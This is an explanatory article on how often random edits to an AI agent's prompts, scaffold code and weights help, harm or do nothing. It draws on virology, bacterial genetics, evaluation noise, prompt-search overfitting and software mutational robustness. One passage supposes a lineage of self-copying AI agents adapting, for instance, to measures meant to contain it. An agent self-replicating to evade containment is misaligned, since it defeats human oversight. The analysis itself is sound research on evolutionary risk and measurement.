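# How Often Random Edits to an AI Agent's Prompts, Code and Weights Help, Harm or Do Nothing

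## What is a distribution of fitness effects, and how does the idea apply to an AI agent?

When an organism reproduces, the copy of its genome sometimes contains errors, called mutations. Most mutations do damage or make no noticeable difference, and a few help. The distribution of fitness effects gives the probability that a new mutation changes fitness by each possible amount, from killing the organism to making it much better at leaving descendants. Geneticists have tried to measure it since the 1960s in viruses, bacteria, yeast, worms and flies.

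We can ask the same question about an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent consists of files that hold numbers, text and code. We can change the files at random, run the changed agent and see whether it does better, worse or the same. Researchers in software testing, prompt optimisation and neural-network training have run versions of this experiment, often under other names.

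### Fitness, the selection coefficient and a small example

Fitness has a narrow meaning here. It is the expected number of viable copies that an organism or an agent leaves, where a viable copy is one that works and can itself reproduce. The selection coefficient, written s, is the proportional change in fitness that a mutation causes. If the parent has fitness w and the mutant has fitness w′, then

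s = (w′ − w) / w

A mutation is beneficial if s is positive, neutral if s = 0, deleterious if s is negative, and lethal if s = −1.

Suppose a parent leaves 2.0 viable copies on average, and 100 offspring each carry one random mutation. Thirty of them do not function at all (s = −1), forty leave 1.8 copies (s = −0.10), twenty-seven leave 2.0 (s = 0), and three leave 2.1 (s = +0.05). The average s is about −0.34, but it is a poor guide to what happens next, because the thirty nonfunctional offspring leave no copies while the three improved ones multiply. A version with s = 0.05 gains 5% on its parent every generation, which compounds to a factor of about 130 over 100 generations.

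No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so "neutral" always needs a tolerance. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, counted a bacterial mutation as neutral if s was within 0.05 of zero in one growth medium and within 0.025 in another, which was about their measurement error. Even with better instruments, chance would still outweigh any effect much smaller than 1/N in a population of N individuals, so an advantage of 0.01% is effectively neutral in a population of 1,000.

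### What biologists have measured

Small viruses give the clearest data, because researchers can deliberately build each mutant and test it individually. In *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016) used a script to pick random positions and substitutions across the influenza genome, then built viruses that each carried one changed letter. They called a mutation lethal only after three separate attempts to produce the virus had failed. They grew each surviving mutant in cultured human lung cells alongside a tagged copy of the unmutated virus, and tracked which of the two increased its share over several rounds of infection.

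Of the 95 mutants in the genome-wide sample, 31.6% were lethal. The viable ones had a mean fitness of 0.80 relative to the parent. In a larger set of 128, which oversampled the genes for two surface proteins, seven mutants had a fitness between 1.05 and 1.15. This suggests that about 5% were beneficial, but the estimate is uncertain because many values that close to 1 did not differ significantly from 1.

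Other small viruses look much the same. Visher and colleagues set their result beside earlier ones from Sanjuán, Elena and co-workers, who had found 39.6% of 48 random mutations lethal in vesicular stomatitis virus, 40.9% of 66 in tobacco etch virus and 20.0% of 45 in ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria. According to *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, mutations that do not kill such RNA viruses cut their fitness by 10–13% on average. (The influenza survivors lost 20% on the competition scale, but about 12% once Visher and colleagues converted their data to growth rates. Even the unit matters.)

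Bacteria tolerate more mutations. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues studied *E. coli* from an experiment in which twelve populations have grown in the same low-sugar medium for more than 75,000 generations. They inserted a mobile stretch of DNA, which usually disables any gene it lands in, at over 100,000 places in the genome. Then they grew all the mutants together and sequenced the mixture at intervals. A mutant whose share of the mixture shrinks has a negative s, and the rate of shrinkage gives its size. The team did this for the ancestor and for descendants from generations 2,000 and 15,000, whose fitness had risen by roughly 25% and 50%.

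The third case is a simulation, which has almost no measurement error. *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules* gives the shares of mutations that help, harm or do nothing in simulated RNA sequences that have evolved to equilibrium, where further improvement is hard to find.

| System and type of mutation | Harmful or lethal | Neutral or nearly so | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
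| Influenza A, single-letter changes (128 mutants) | 57% | 37% | 5% |
| *E. coli* ancestor, insertions | 20.5% | 72.7% | 6.8% |
| *E. coli* after 2,000 generations, insertions | 21.0% | 74.7% | 4.3% |
| *E. coli* after 15,000 generations, insertions | 19.6% | 77.2% | 3.2% |
| Simulated RNA at equilibrium | 46.3% | 53.1% | 0.6% |

The bacterial rows probably understate the share of lethal insertions, because a cell that dies from its insertion never reaches the competition. The beneficial shares are also uncertain. In a separate experiment, Couce and colleagues counted only effects above s = 0.03, the smallest they could reliably tell from noise, and found a beneficial share of 0.9% for the ancestor and 0.5% for descendants from generation 50,000. The ancestor's beneficial share therefore differs more than sevenfold between two careful experiments in the same medium, mostly, it seems, because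 of how finely the experimenters divided the genes and what cutoff they used for beneficial effects.

An older method counts successes instead of testing mutants one at a time. Perfeito, Fernandes and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive mutations in bacteria*, let *E. coli* evolve while it carried a harmless, fast-changing DNA marker. When a cell acquires a beneficial mutation and its descendants spread, the variant of the marker in that cell spreads with them, so a sudden rise of one variant betrays the event. The number of such events, k, then yields the beneficial mutation rate U through a formula that BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, reproduces:

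U = k / (N × 2s × T)

In T generations, a population of effective size N produces N × U × T beneficial mutations. Chance wipes out most of them while they are still rare, and each survives this stage with a probability of about 2s. The experimenter therefore expects to see N × U × T × 2s events, and solving for U gives the formula.

Perfeito and colleagues estimated a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ beneficial mutations per genome per generation, with a mean advantage of 1%. This rate was 1,000 times as high as previous estimates. In large populations, several beneficial mutations spread at once and crowd each other out before anyone can detect them, so the team used populations small enough to limit this.

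Dividing that per-generation rate by the total mutation rate gives the fraction of mutations that are beneficial. Sane and colleagues measured about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ mutations per DNA letter per generation in ordinary *E. coli*, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ across its genome of 4.6 million letters. On those numbers, roughly one mutation in twenty (5%) is beneficial, whereas the older estimates would have implied one in twenty thousand. The calculation is rough because the strains and conditions differ, but the result is close to the 6.8% in the table.

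### The parts of an agent that copies inherit

An edit matters to evolution only if copies inherit it. A copy of an AI agent inherits the agent's weights, prompts and scaffold.

The weights are the numbers inside the language model, often many billions, that determine which text it produces for a given input. A random edit might change a single weight from 0.013 to 0.021, or add a small random amount to every weight at once. Prompts are the standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the model receives before it starts a task. An edit might delete a sentence, replace "briefly" with "thoroughly" or shuffle the worked examples. The scaffold is the program code around the model that assembles the prompts, runs the tools the model calls, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. An edit might delete a line of this code or lower the limit on attempts from ten to nine.

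What the model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the agent writes it to a file that its copies also receive. Such a memory file then works much like an extra part of the prompt.

Cells inevitably make some mistakes when they copy DNA, but copying a file almost never introduces an error, and a routine check catches the rare ones. Most edits to an agent therefore come from a mutation operator, a procedure that somebody has chosen, such as deleting a random statement, adding noise of a certain size to the weights, or asking a language model for a rewrite. An edit is "random" here if it is made without regard to whether it will help or harm. A language model that reads the agent's failures and proposes a repair is also a mutation operator, but its edits are hardly random in this sense.

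### Edit, score, select, repeat

Evolutionary search uses such edits. The experimenter takes a working agent as the parent, applies the mutation operator to produce a batch of offspring, runs each one on a set of tasks and records its score. The best offspring replaces the parent if it scored higher, and the cycle repeats. Many systems keep a pool of good versions so that the whole search does not depend on one lucky score.

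The fraction of edits that are beneficial determines how many offspring this procedure must evaluate to find an improvement. Suppose the parent solves 60 of 100 tasks and 2% of random edits raise that number. A batch of 50 offspring then contains at least one improvement about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. If only one edit in 5,000 helps, a batch of the same size contains an improvement about 1% of the time, and the experimenter has to evaluate about 5,000 offspring, on average, for each improvement.

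Natural selection goes through the same cycle without an experimenter, because versions that leave more copies become more common. The beneficial fraction therefore affects how fast a lineage of AI copies (an agent and the descendants that inherit its edits) could adapt, for instance to measures meant to contain it. The number of useful edits per generation is the beneficial fraction times the number of new edits in the population. Among 10,000 copies with one new edit each, a fraction of one in a hundred produces a hundred improvements per generation, while one in a million produces, on average, one improvement every hundred generations. Predicting whether blind evolution of AI agents would be quick or hopelessly slow requires at least a rough estimate of this fraction.

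### Why no single number exists

The distribution depends on the parent, the mutation operator and the environment. Changing any of them changes the fraction of mutations that are beneficial, sometimes by a lot.

Sane and colleagues' work on bacteria isolates the effect of the mutation operator about as well as any study has. DNA has four letters, which fall into two chemical classes. A transition swaps a letter for the other one in its class, and a transversion swaps it for one from the opposite class. *E. coli* makes more transitions than chance would predict. By deleting DNA repair genes, the team produced strains whose single-letter errors ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They then measured the effects of about 100 single mutations in each of seven strains. The share of mutations that were beneficial was about 2.5 to 12 times as high in the strains that mostly made transversions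 as in those that mostly made transitions. Their explanation is that many good transitions have already arisen and been kept over the course of evolution, while good transversions remain largely untried. This explanation is incomplete, because three strains with nearly identical biases still differed from one another in one of the two growth media.

In the same experiment, the effects of mutations also depended on the environment. In a rich broth, the median mutation's effect on growth rate ranged from a 17.5% loss to a 2.5% gain, depending on the strain. In a minimal medium with glucose, the range was from a 1.3% loss to a 6.3% gain, so in at least one strain more than half of all random mutations helped. This is hard to reconcile with the textbook rule that beneficial mutations are rare. Sane and colleagues corrected for the most obvious bias, the tendency of faster-growing mutants to turn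 up more often in the sample, and the share of beneficial mutations remained high.

The distribution also depends on the parent. The table above shows the beneficial share falling by half as *E. coli* adapted, but a list of good edits goes out of date faster than their overall share changes. Couce and colleagues found that, of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped after 2,000 generations, while 76.9% had become neutral and 17.2% harmful. Other insertions that were neutral or harmful in the ancestor had become beneficial.

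Other members of the population are part of the environment too. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the advantage of five well-known beneficial mutations from the same long-running *E. coli* experiment depended on how common the mutations already were. Biologists had considered these mutations beneficial under all circumstances.

These ideas also apply to agents, whose environment includes their tasks, tools, computing budget and any other agents competing for the same work. An instruction to answer only in a fixed data format helps when another program reads the output but annoys a person who wants advice. Deleting a random character from program code often stops the program from running, while deleting one from a prompt may have no effect. The fraction of edits that help therefore depends on the environment and on what is edited, so a single figure for all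 AI agents would not be very informative.

### Task score and fitness

Nearly all studies of AI agents measure a task score, such as the share of programming problems solved or questions answered correctly, rather than fitness, which is the number of viable copies. The two often rise and fall together, but not necessarily.

Each copy of a hypothetical agent attempts 100 tasks, earns $1 for each one it solves, pays for its computing, spends the remaining money on launching new copies at $25 each, and then shuts down. The parent solves 60 tasks and spends $30 on computing, which leaves $30, enough for 1.2 new copies on average.

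Now suppose a random edit to the prompt makes the agent check its answers more often. It solves 66 tasks, a tenth more than before, but its computing bill rises to $50, and the remaining $16 buys only 0.64 copies. This gives s = −0.47, and the lineage dies out because each copy leaves fewer than one successor. A different edit removes an existing checking step. The agent then solves 57 tasks on $20 of computing, which leaves $37 and buys 1.48 copies, so s = +0.23. The first edit is beneficial and the second deleterious when measured by benchmark score, but the reverse is true when measured by fitness.

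An edit that breaks the routine for launching copies is lethal, even though it leaves the task score unchanged. People currently do most of the copying of AI systems, so an edit that makes an agent cheaper or more pleasant to use could increase its number of copies without improving any of its answers.

Biologists also use stand-ins for fitness. Sane and colleagues used the maximum growth rate, which leaves out how well a cell survives once the food is gone. Even stand-ins that involve reproduction, as these do, can mislead. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, one of which replicated faster. The faster one prevailed under ordinary conditions, but when the team added chemicals that raise the mutation rate, the slower one prevailed because mutations did it less damage. Similarly,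 in a lineage of agents under repeated random edits, the top scorer could lose to a version that scores a little lower but breaks less often.

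## How is the beneficial fraction measured, and how much of it is noise?

An agent's score depends partly on luck, so the share of edited versions that outscore the original isn't necessarily the share of edits that help. If an experimenter makes 500 random edits to an agent, 200 of the edited versions (40%) could easily outscore the original even if none of the edits had a real effect.

### The procedure

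1. Fix one parent: save its weights, prompts, scaffold and settings, and make every edit to that saved version.
2. State the mutation operator exactly. "Delete one sentence of the prompt, each with equal probability" is exact, while "make small changes to the prompt" is not.
3. Draw edits from the operator and keep all of them, including those that crash the agent. Dropping the crashes would raise the beneficial fraction.
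4. Score the parent and every offspring on the same tasks.
5. Count the offspring that beat the parent by at least a margin m, and divide by the number of edits drawn. (If m is zero, count only those that score strictly higher.)

The number of edits tested limits how small a beneficial fraction the experiment can detect. If none of 300 edits helps, the true fraction could still be 1%, since there would then be about a 5% chance of finding no helpful edits (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

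### How chance distorts the count

Suppose the parent solves 70% of 200 tasks. Its score would vary across samples of 200 similar tasks, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. If the parent and the offspring were tested on separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be 4.6 points.

Testing the parent and offspring on the same tasks reduces noise, because the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose a neutral edit flips 20 of the 200 answers, with each flip equally likely to fix a wrong answer or break a right one. The difference in score then has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5 tasks, or 2.2 percentage points. By the binomial distribution, the offspring beats the parent 41% of the time, loses 41% and ties 18%. If any gain counts as beneficial (m = 0), a study of 500 such edits would find a beneficial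 fraction of about 41% when the true value is zero.

An edit that flips 20 of 200 answers is realistic. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. The variance they measured implies that a rewrite changed roughly 3–20% of the answers.

A model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, even without an edit. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with its sampling temperature at zero so that it should always choose the most likely next word. In three repetitions, between 4.5% and 8% of the problems changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. This happened mainly because the server processed many requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic. Sending requests one at a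 time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

Small differences between runs can grow more when an agent works in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Scores vary more on small test sets. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that two evaluations of the same agent differed by 0.3–3.7 points on most benchmarks but by about 11 on one with 50 tasks.

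Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of tasks, and prediction variance comes from the different answers a model gives to the same task. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only the prediction variance. An experimenter can ignore the data variance only when asking whether an edit helps on these 200 tasks, rather than on tasks of this kind in general.

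Every offspring is compared with the same parent score, so if the parent scored high by chance, all the edits look worse than they are. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half of the noise variance was shared in this way. In the example above, that would be a shared error with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. About 16% of neutral edits would appear to help if the parent scored 1.6 points too high, and about 84% would if it scored 1.6 points too low. Using more tasks and running the parent repeatedly reduce this error, but testing more edits does not.

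### Why the best edit disappoints

The highest of 500 draws from a bell curve is on average about three standard deviations above the mean. So the best of 500 neutral edits in the example would look nearly 7 points better than the parent if their errors were independent, and about 5 points better if half the noise variance were shared. The apparent gain would vanish on new tasks, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

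In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompt searches with eleven models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Part of that gap arises because the reference value is an average over the shortlisted prompts, not the score of the top one.

Hu and Tang found much larger gaps with small selection sets. Their models proposed up to four rewrites at a time, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. After 20 rounds with 16 selection tasks, the score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 tasks held out from selection. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment that started from a competent instruction and used 16 selection tasks, the selection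 score rose by 12.5 points on one classification problem and 14.1 on another, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and stayed the same on the second. When Hu and Tang started GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, from its own best program with 16 validation tasks, the validation score rose by 25 points on both problems, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 4.1.

Many of the individual edits such a search keeps also bring no real gain. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied the usual rule, "keep the edit if the score went up", with 40 arithmetic questions and then checked each kept edit on 120 fresh ones. It found no gain from 30–42% of the kept edits when one large improvement was available, and from 72–100% when no real improvement was available.

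### Separating real effects from noise

Comparing results problem by problem (pairing) and repeating runs both reduce noise, and they work best together. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

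Smaller gains take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Scoring 500 edits 36 times each on 500 tasks would take nine million attempts.

Requiring a minimum gain takes less compute. If an edit in the 200-task example must gain at least 10 tasks (5 points) to count as beneficial, 2% of neutral edits pass instead of 41%. But an edit that flips 20 answers and has a true gain of 2 points passes about 13% of the time, so the study measures the share of edits with large benefits and misses many small improvements.

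Some of the minimum gains required to accept an edit are smaller than the noise. Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, accepted an edit only if it raised average reward over 20 game episodes by a set minimum. Under their stricter selection rule, raising this minimum from 0 to 0.10 cut the number of accepted edits from 26 to 4 across ten settings. Yet one unedited agent's success rate on the same 20 door-opening episodes ranged from 30% to 65%, depending only on the random seed.

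To choose a margin, the experimenter can score unchanged copies of the parent as if they were offspring and see how often they "improve". One such check is not enough. Xu and colleagues took problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, reran the model unchanged, and counted how many problems it solved at least twice. The first comparison gave 0 of 25, so two successes seemed a safe threshold, but over 110 comparisons the rate was 5.8%. They estimate that measuring this rate reliably takes about nine baseline runs, and that even four are too few. Unchanged copies also understate the noise, because a neutral edit that makes the agent work differently flips more answers than a rerun does.

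False positives matter most when real improvements are rare. Let f be the true beneficial fraction, p the probability that a beneficial edit passes the test, and α the probability that any other edit passes. The share of edits that pass is then

observed share = f × p + (1 − f) × α

and solving for f gives

f = (observed share − α) / (p − α)

Suppose 5 of 500 edits really help, p is 80% and α is 5%, the conventional significance level. About 4 real improvements and 25 false ones pass, so the observed share is 5.8% although f is 1%. The formula recovers the 1%, but with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the experiment cannot show that f is above zero. A study of rare improvements needs a much smaller α, many more edits or a second round of testing.

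In the second round, the experimenter scores the winners and the parent again on held-out tasks. In the example with no margin, about 206 of 500 neutral edits pass the first round, about 85 of those pass the second, and about 35 pass the third. With the 5-point margin, about 10 pass the first round and most likely none pass the second. Real improvements can also fail the first round, so a careful experimenter retests a random sample of the rejected edits to estimate how many improvements were missed.

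Held-out scores are unbiased but still noisy. Hu and Tang calculated that scoring a run's first and last instructions on 64 held-out tasks removes the average bias from the apparent gain, but individual estimates are still off by about 6 points.

It is also possible to estimate the distribution of true effects without deciding which individual edits are real. Independent variances add, so the noise can be subtracted:

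variance of true effects = variance of measured effects − variance of noise

Suppose the measured effects average −4 points with a standard deviation of 3.0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2. The true effects then have a standard deviation of √(9 − 5) = 2.0. If both distributions are bell curves, 9% of the edits appear to beat the parent, but only 2.3% really do. The noise subtracted here must exclude the error that all offspring share through the parent, since that error shifts every measured effect equally and adds nothing to their spread. (Hu and Tang made this mistake in their pilot study and subtracted too much.)

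The subtraction gives the spread of the true effects but not the shape of their distribution. Beneficial edits lie in the tail, where assuming the wrong shape causes the largest errors. Hu and Tang used this kind of model to predict how much of a winner's lead would remain on held-out tasks. Their average error was about twice as large when they assumed a bell curve as when they used the distribution of effects they had observed, which included occasional disastrous rewrites.

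*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests to show that an edit is neutral within a stated tolerance. These tests check whether the data rule out any effect larger than that tolerance.

### Ties, search logs and unpublished failures

One bias that remains even with unlimited tasks comes from the definition of success. Some studies count an edit as successful if the offspring "matches or exceeds" its parent, which includes every neutral edit. By that definition, the beneficial share for the *E. coli* ancestor in the earlier table would be 79.5% instead of 6.8%. ZayxShawn does the reverse and counts an edit that leaves accuracy unchanged as a false gain. In the experiment with one real improvement, 30% of the kept edits for the larger model were false gains but only 10% did harm, so most of the false gains left accuracy unchanged.

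Logs from search runs contain thousands of scored edits, but after the first round, every parent is a version that won an earlier comparison. Like the adapted *E. coli*, it has fewer improvements left to find. Luck probably also raised its score on the selection tasks, which makes that score harder for later edits to beat. In a set of Hu and Tang's runs, the share of rewrites that beat their parent on the selection tasks fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On held-out tasks, it fell only from 50% to 16%. Most of the late held-out gains were too small to distinguish from zero, though, and the share of rewrites with a held-out gain above 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%. Much of the decline therefore seems to be real, but how much depends on how large a gain must be to count as an improvement.

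Logs can also be incomplete. GEPA, for example, first tries each proposed edit on a few tasks, and only the edits that pass this screen get scores on the full validation set.

Searches that find nothing are less likely to be published, so published results are a biased sample. Xu and colleagues trained a model on the answers that won a majority vote among its own attempts, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so a team that ran only the first seed could have reported a 4-point gain. There seems to be no direct count of unpublished failures. The nearest evidence is an audit, cited by Hu and Tang, of 41 papers on self-improving agents. According to the audit's title, most of them fail two or more "evaluation traps".

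### What a study needs to report

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that anyone who compares two models publish the paired difference and its standard error along with the scores. A beneficial fraction needs more context than that. Two studies can be compared only if both state:

- which parent they used, how they chose it and how it scored over repeated runs
- the mutation operator, the size of an edit and the number of edits drawn, including duplicates and crashes
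- the score, the number of tasks, the runs per task and whether parent and offspring took the same tasks
- the margin and the treatment of ties
- how often unchanged copies of the parent passed the same test
- how many winners held up on fresh tasks
- a confidence interval for the fraction and, ideally, the result of every edit, so that others can apply a different margin

A hypothetical result in this form reads: "We deleted one random sentence from the prompt in each of 2,000 copies of the agent. Of these, 22 (1.1%, 95% interval 0.7–1.7%) gained at least 3 points on 1,000 tasks and again on 1,000 fresh ones. None of 200 unchanged copies gained that much on both sets."

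## What do random edits to program code do?

An agent's scaffold is ordinary program code, and software engineers have studied random edits to code for more than 30 years. In mutation testing, the oldest form of this work, they deliberately damage a program to see whether its tests catch the damage. If the tests miss an edit, that is usually considered a weakness in the tests. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2014) instead treated the edits that tests miss as a property of the program and measured how common they are.

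The researchers took 22 programs that passed all their tests, from a 29-line sorting routine to a 59,000-line audio encoder. They edited both the source code of each program and the assembly code (elementary processor instructions) that a compiler makes from it. Each edit copied a random statement or instruction to another place, deleted one, or swapped two. An edit was neutral if the edited program compiled and still passed every test. To avoid inflating the count of neutral edits, the researchers edited only code that at least one test runs, and if several variants compiled to the same instructions, they counted them as one.

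On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral. Scores for individual programs ranged from 21.2% to 90.4%, with the highest for the assembly code of an image library. The source-code scores are oddly uniform, with 11 of the 14 production programs between 33.0% and 33.4%, possibly because of something in the sampling. Still, an exhaustive count on another program found a similar rate. In *Evolving Software*, Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023) made every possible single edit of a similar kind to the tested parts of units, a small program that converts measurements. Of 41,344 edits, 14,726 (35.6%) were neutral.

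The other two-thirds of edits do damage, but they don't all stop the program from running. Schulte and colleagues edited a bubble sort, a simple sorting program, and found that 84.8% of the variants compiled and ran without crashing, but only about 27% passed the real tests. So roughly 15% of the edits made the program crash or fail to compile, and nearly 60% left a program that ran but gave wrong answers.

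Java programs seem less tolerant. Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, added, deleted or replaced statements in six widely used Java libraries. They report that 23.9% of the variants were neutral, but they left out variants that did not compile. Counted as Schulte and colleagues counted, the share is 13.0%. Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, tested a million random patches on the most heavily used parts of ten Java programs. (Researchers have since used Gin, their editing tool, to compare blind edits with edits written by a language model.)

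| Study | Code edited | Neutral share of all single edits |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues | 22 programs, source and assembly | 36.8% |
| Renzullo and colleagues, 2023 | units, source | 35.6% |
| Harrand and colleagues | six Java libraries, source | 13.0% |
| Petke and colleagues | ten Java programs, statement edits | 12–34% |

The effect of a random edit depends heavily on the type of edit. In the experiments of Petke and colleagues, a typical project passed its tests after 30.2% of statement deletions but only 11.6% of statement copies. Harrand and colleagues found the reverse, with 51.8% of added statements neutral against 22.5% of deletions. The results probably differ because Harrand and colleagues added code differently. A statement copied to a random place often refers to variables that do not exist there, so the program fails to compile. Harrand and colleagues renamed the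 variables to fit and counted only the variants that compiled.

Edits that ignore the programming language's grammar do worse. Petke and colleagues found that edits to whole lines passed about a third as often as edits to whole statements, because a line can contain only part of a statement. In the most extreme case, a single wrong byte can break a model that copies itself.

### Why many edits leave the output correct

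There are many ways to write a correct program, and some of them differ by a single edit. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by moving the small items to the left and the large ones to the right, then calling itself once on each part. Schulte and colleagues point out that swapping these two calls doesn't change the result, because neither call touches the other's part of the list.

They also inspected 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly, but at least 29 did something differently from the original. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter, six did redundant work, and one lost an optimisation. All of these count as neutral in tests that check only the output, although a change in speed could affect an agent's fitness.

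Harrand and colleagues looked at which parts of a program tolerate edits. Calls to other functions and assignments of values to variables were the most tolerant. Programmers often create a variable a few lines before they give it a value, so anything an edit stores there in the meantime is soon overwritten. Statements that return a function's final result tolerated few additions. When the team read through dozens of neutral variants, they found several recurring reasons:

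- The code had no single right answer. A hash function, for instance, turns an object into a number that helps the program look it up, and many different numbers would do.
- The code only saved time, for example by storing a result for later use.
- Another part of the program repeated the same check.
- The code provided an optional feature.

Errors can also disappear on the way to the output, because most operations discard information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so an error that changes the first pair into the second doesn't affect later steps, and multiplying by zero erases any error in the other number. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how often this happens in ten programs he had evolved to compute the Fibonacci sequence. He corrupted one intermediate value at a time, 9.7 million times, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the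 same. Adding 1 to a value did almost exactly as much harm as replacing it with a random 32-bit number.

The chance that an error reached the output fell exponentially with the number of nested operations in between, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every three to five levels. At that rate, only about 1–5% of errors would get through 15 levels. But Langdon's programs had grown for 1,000 generations without a size limit, most to tens of thousands of operations. In the smallest, which had 771 operations, about 7.5% of the positions still affected the output.

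Human-written functions are usually much shallower. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020) examined 386 real bugs and found no errors that vanished inside a single function, although artificial mutations of the same code did produce some. Many of the bugs directly affected the function's return value, and in other cases nothing that ran afterwards could cancel the error. Selection probably explains part of the contrast, since a bug normally enters such a collection because somebody noticed a wrong result, and nobody would notice an error that always vanishes.

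### Does "neutral" only mean "untested"?

An edit could pass every test simply because the tests are poor. The usual measure of test quality is coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Schulte and colleagues compared three groups of programs:

| Programs | Average coverage | Average neutral share | Lowest neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
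| Four benchmark programs with thousands of tests each | about 91% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| Fourteen production programs | 38% | 43.7% | 22.1% |

Test coverage could not explain much here, because the team edited only statements that the tests run. Coverage also shows only that a statement ran, not that any test checked what it did. The table suggests that weak tests inflate the share of neutral edits in production software, by up to 17 percentage points if the sorting programs are a fair comparison. But weak tests cannot explain the 20–30% of edits that remain neutral in small programs with thorough tests.

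The Java results are similar. The number of tests that ran a statement explained only 0.2% of the variation in how often edits to that statement were neutral. But more than half of the statements had only one test, and most of the neutral variants that Harrand and colleagues recognised as bugs were in those statements. Even a large number of tests can miss lost functionality. One edit removed the entire body of a function in a Google library, and all 624 tests that ran the function still passed. Harrand and colleagues class this function as an optional feature, but a user who needs it would call the edit a bug.

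High survival rates for deletions are another sign that tests may miss harmful edits. When Petke and colleagues deleted each statement in turn, the share of deletions that passed the tests ranged from 22% in one project to 82% in another. It is hard to believe that four-fifths of the statements in the busiest parts of a program are useless, especially since the typical function in their sample had only one unit test.

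Schulte and colleagues also collected figures from earlier mutation-testing papers, where 6–10% of edits left a program's behaviour exactly the same, though the mutation operators were different. Identical behaviour is a stricter standard than correctness, since it would exclude most of the 35 bubble sorts. The share of code edits that are truly harmless is therefore probably between 6% and 30%, and any higher figure from a large production program deserves suspicion.

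The distinction matters less for a lineage under selection than for a software engineer. If nothing in the environment uses a feature, an edit that removes it doesn't reduce the number of copies the lineage makes, so the edit is neutral until the environment changes.

### How many blind edits help?

A program that passes all its tests cannot score any higher, so none of the counts above could have found a beneficial edit. To find one, the experimenter needs a program with a known fault. (Ordinary software tests give nearly the same result every time, so noise is a much smaller problem here than with language models.)

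Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a new test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, meaning variants that still passed the original tests, without using the new ones. Finally, they checked whether any variant passed one of the new tests. For 8 of the 11 programs, at least one did.

That result measures how often a search with 5,000 tries succeeds, which can be high even when helpful edits are rare. If one variant in 5,000 fixed a bug, such a search would still succeed 63% of the time. Across all 11 programs, 207 of the 55,000 neutral variants (0.38%) fixed a bug, and 136 of those 207 came from two programs. Since only about a third of random edits are neutral, roughly one edit in 800 helped.

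This figure depends on the bugs. Each program had five known bugs, which left more room for improvement than one bug would. When the team planted more bugs in one of the programs, its variants fixed more of them, almost in proportion. The bugs that the variants fixed most easily were ones that suit simple edits, such as deleting a harmful statement. The variants never repaired a call to the wrong function. Altogether they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, and making 20,000 variants instead of 5,000 did not help.

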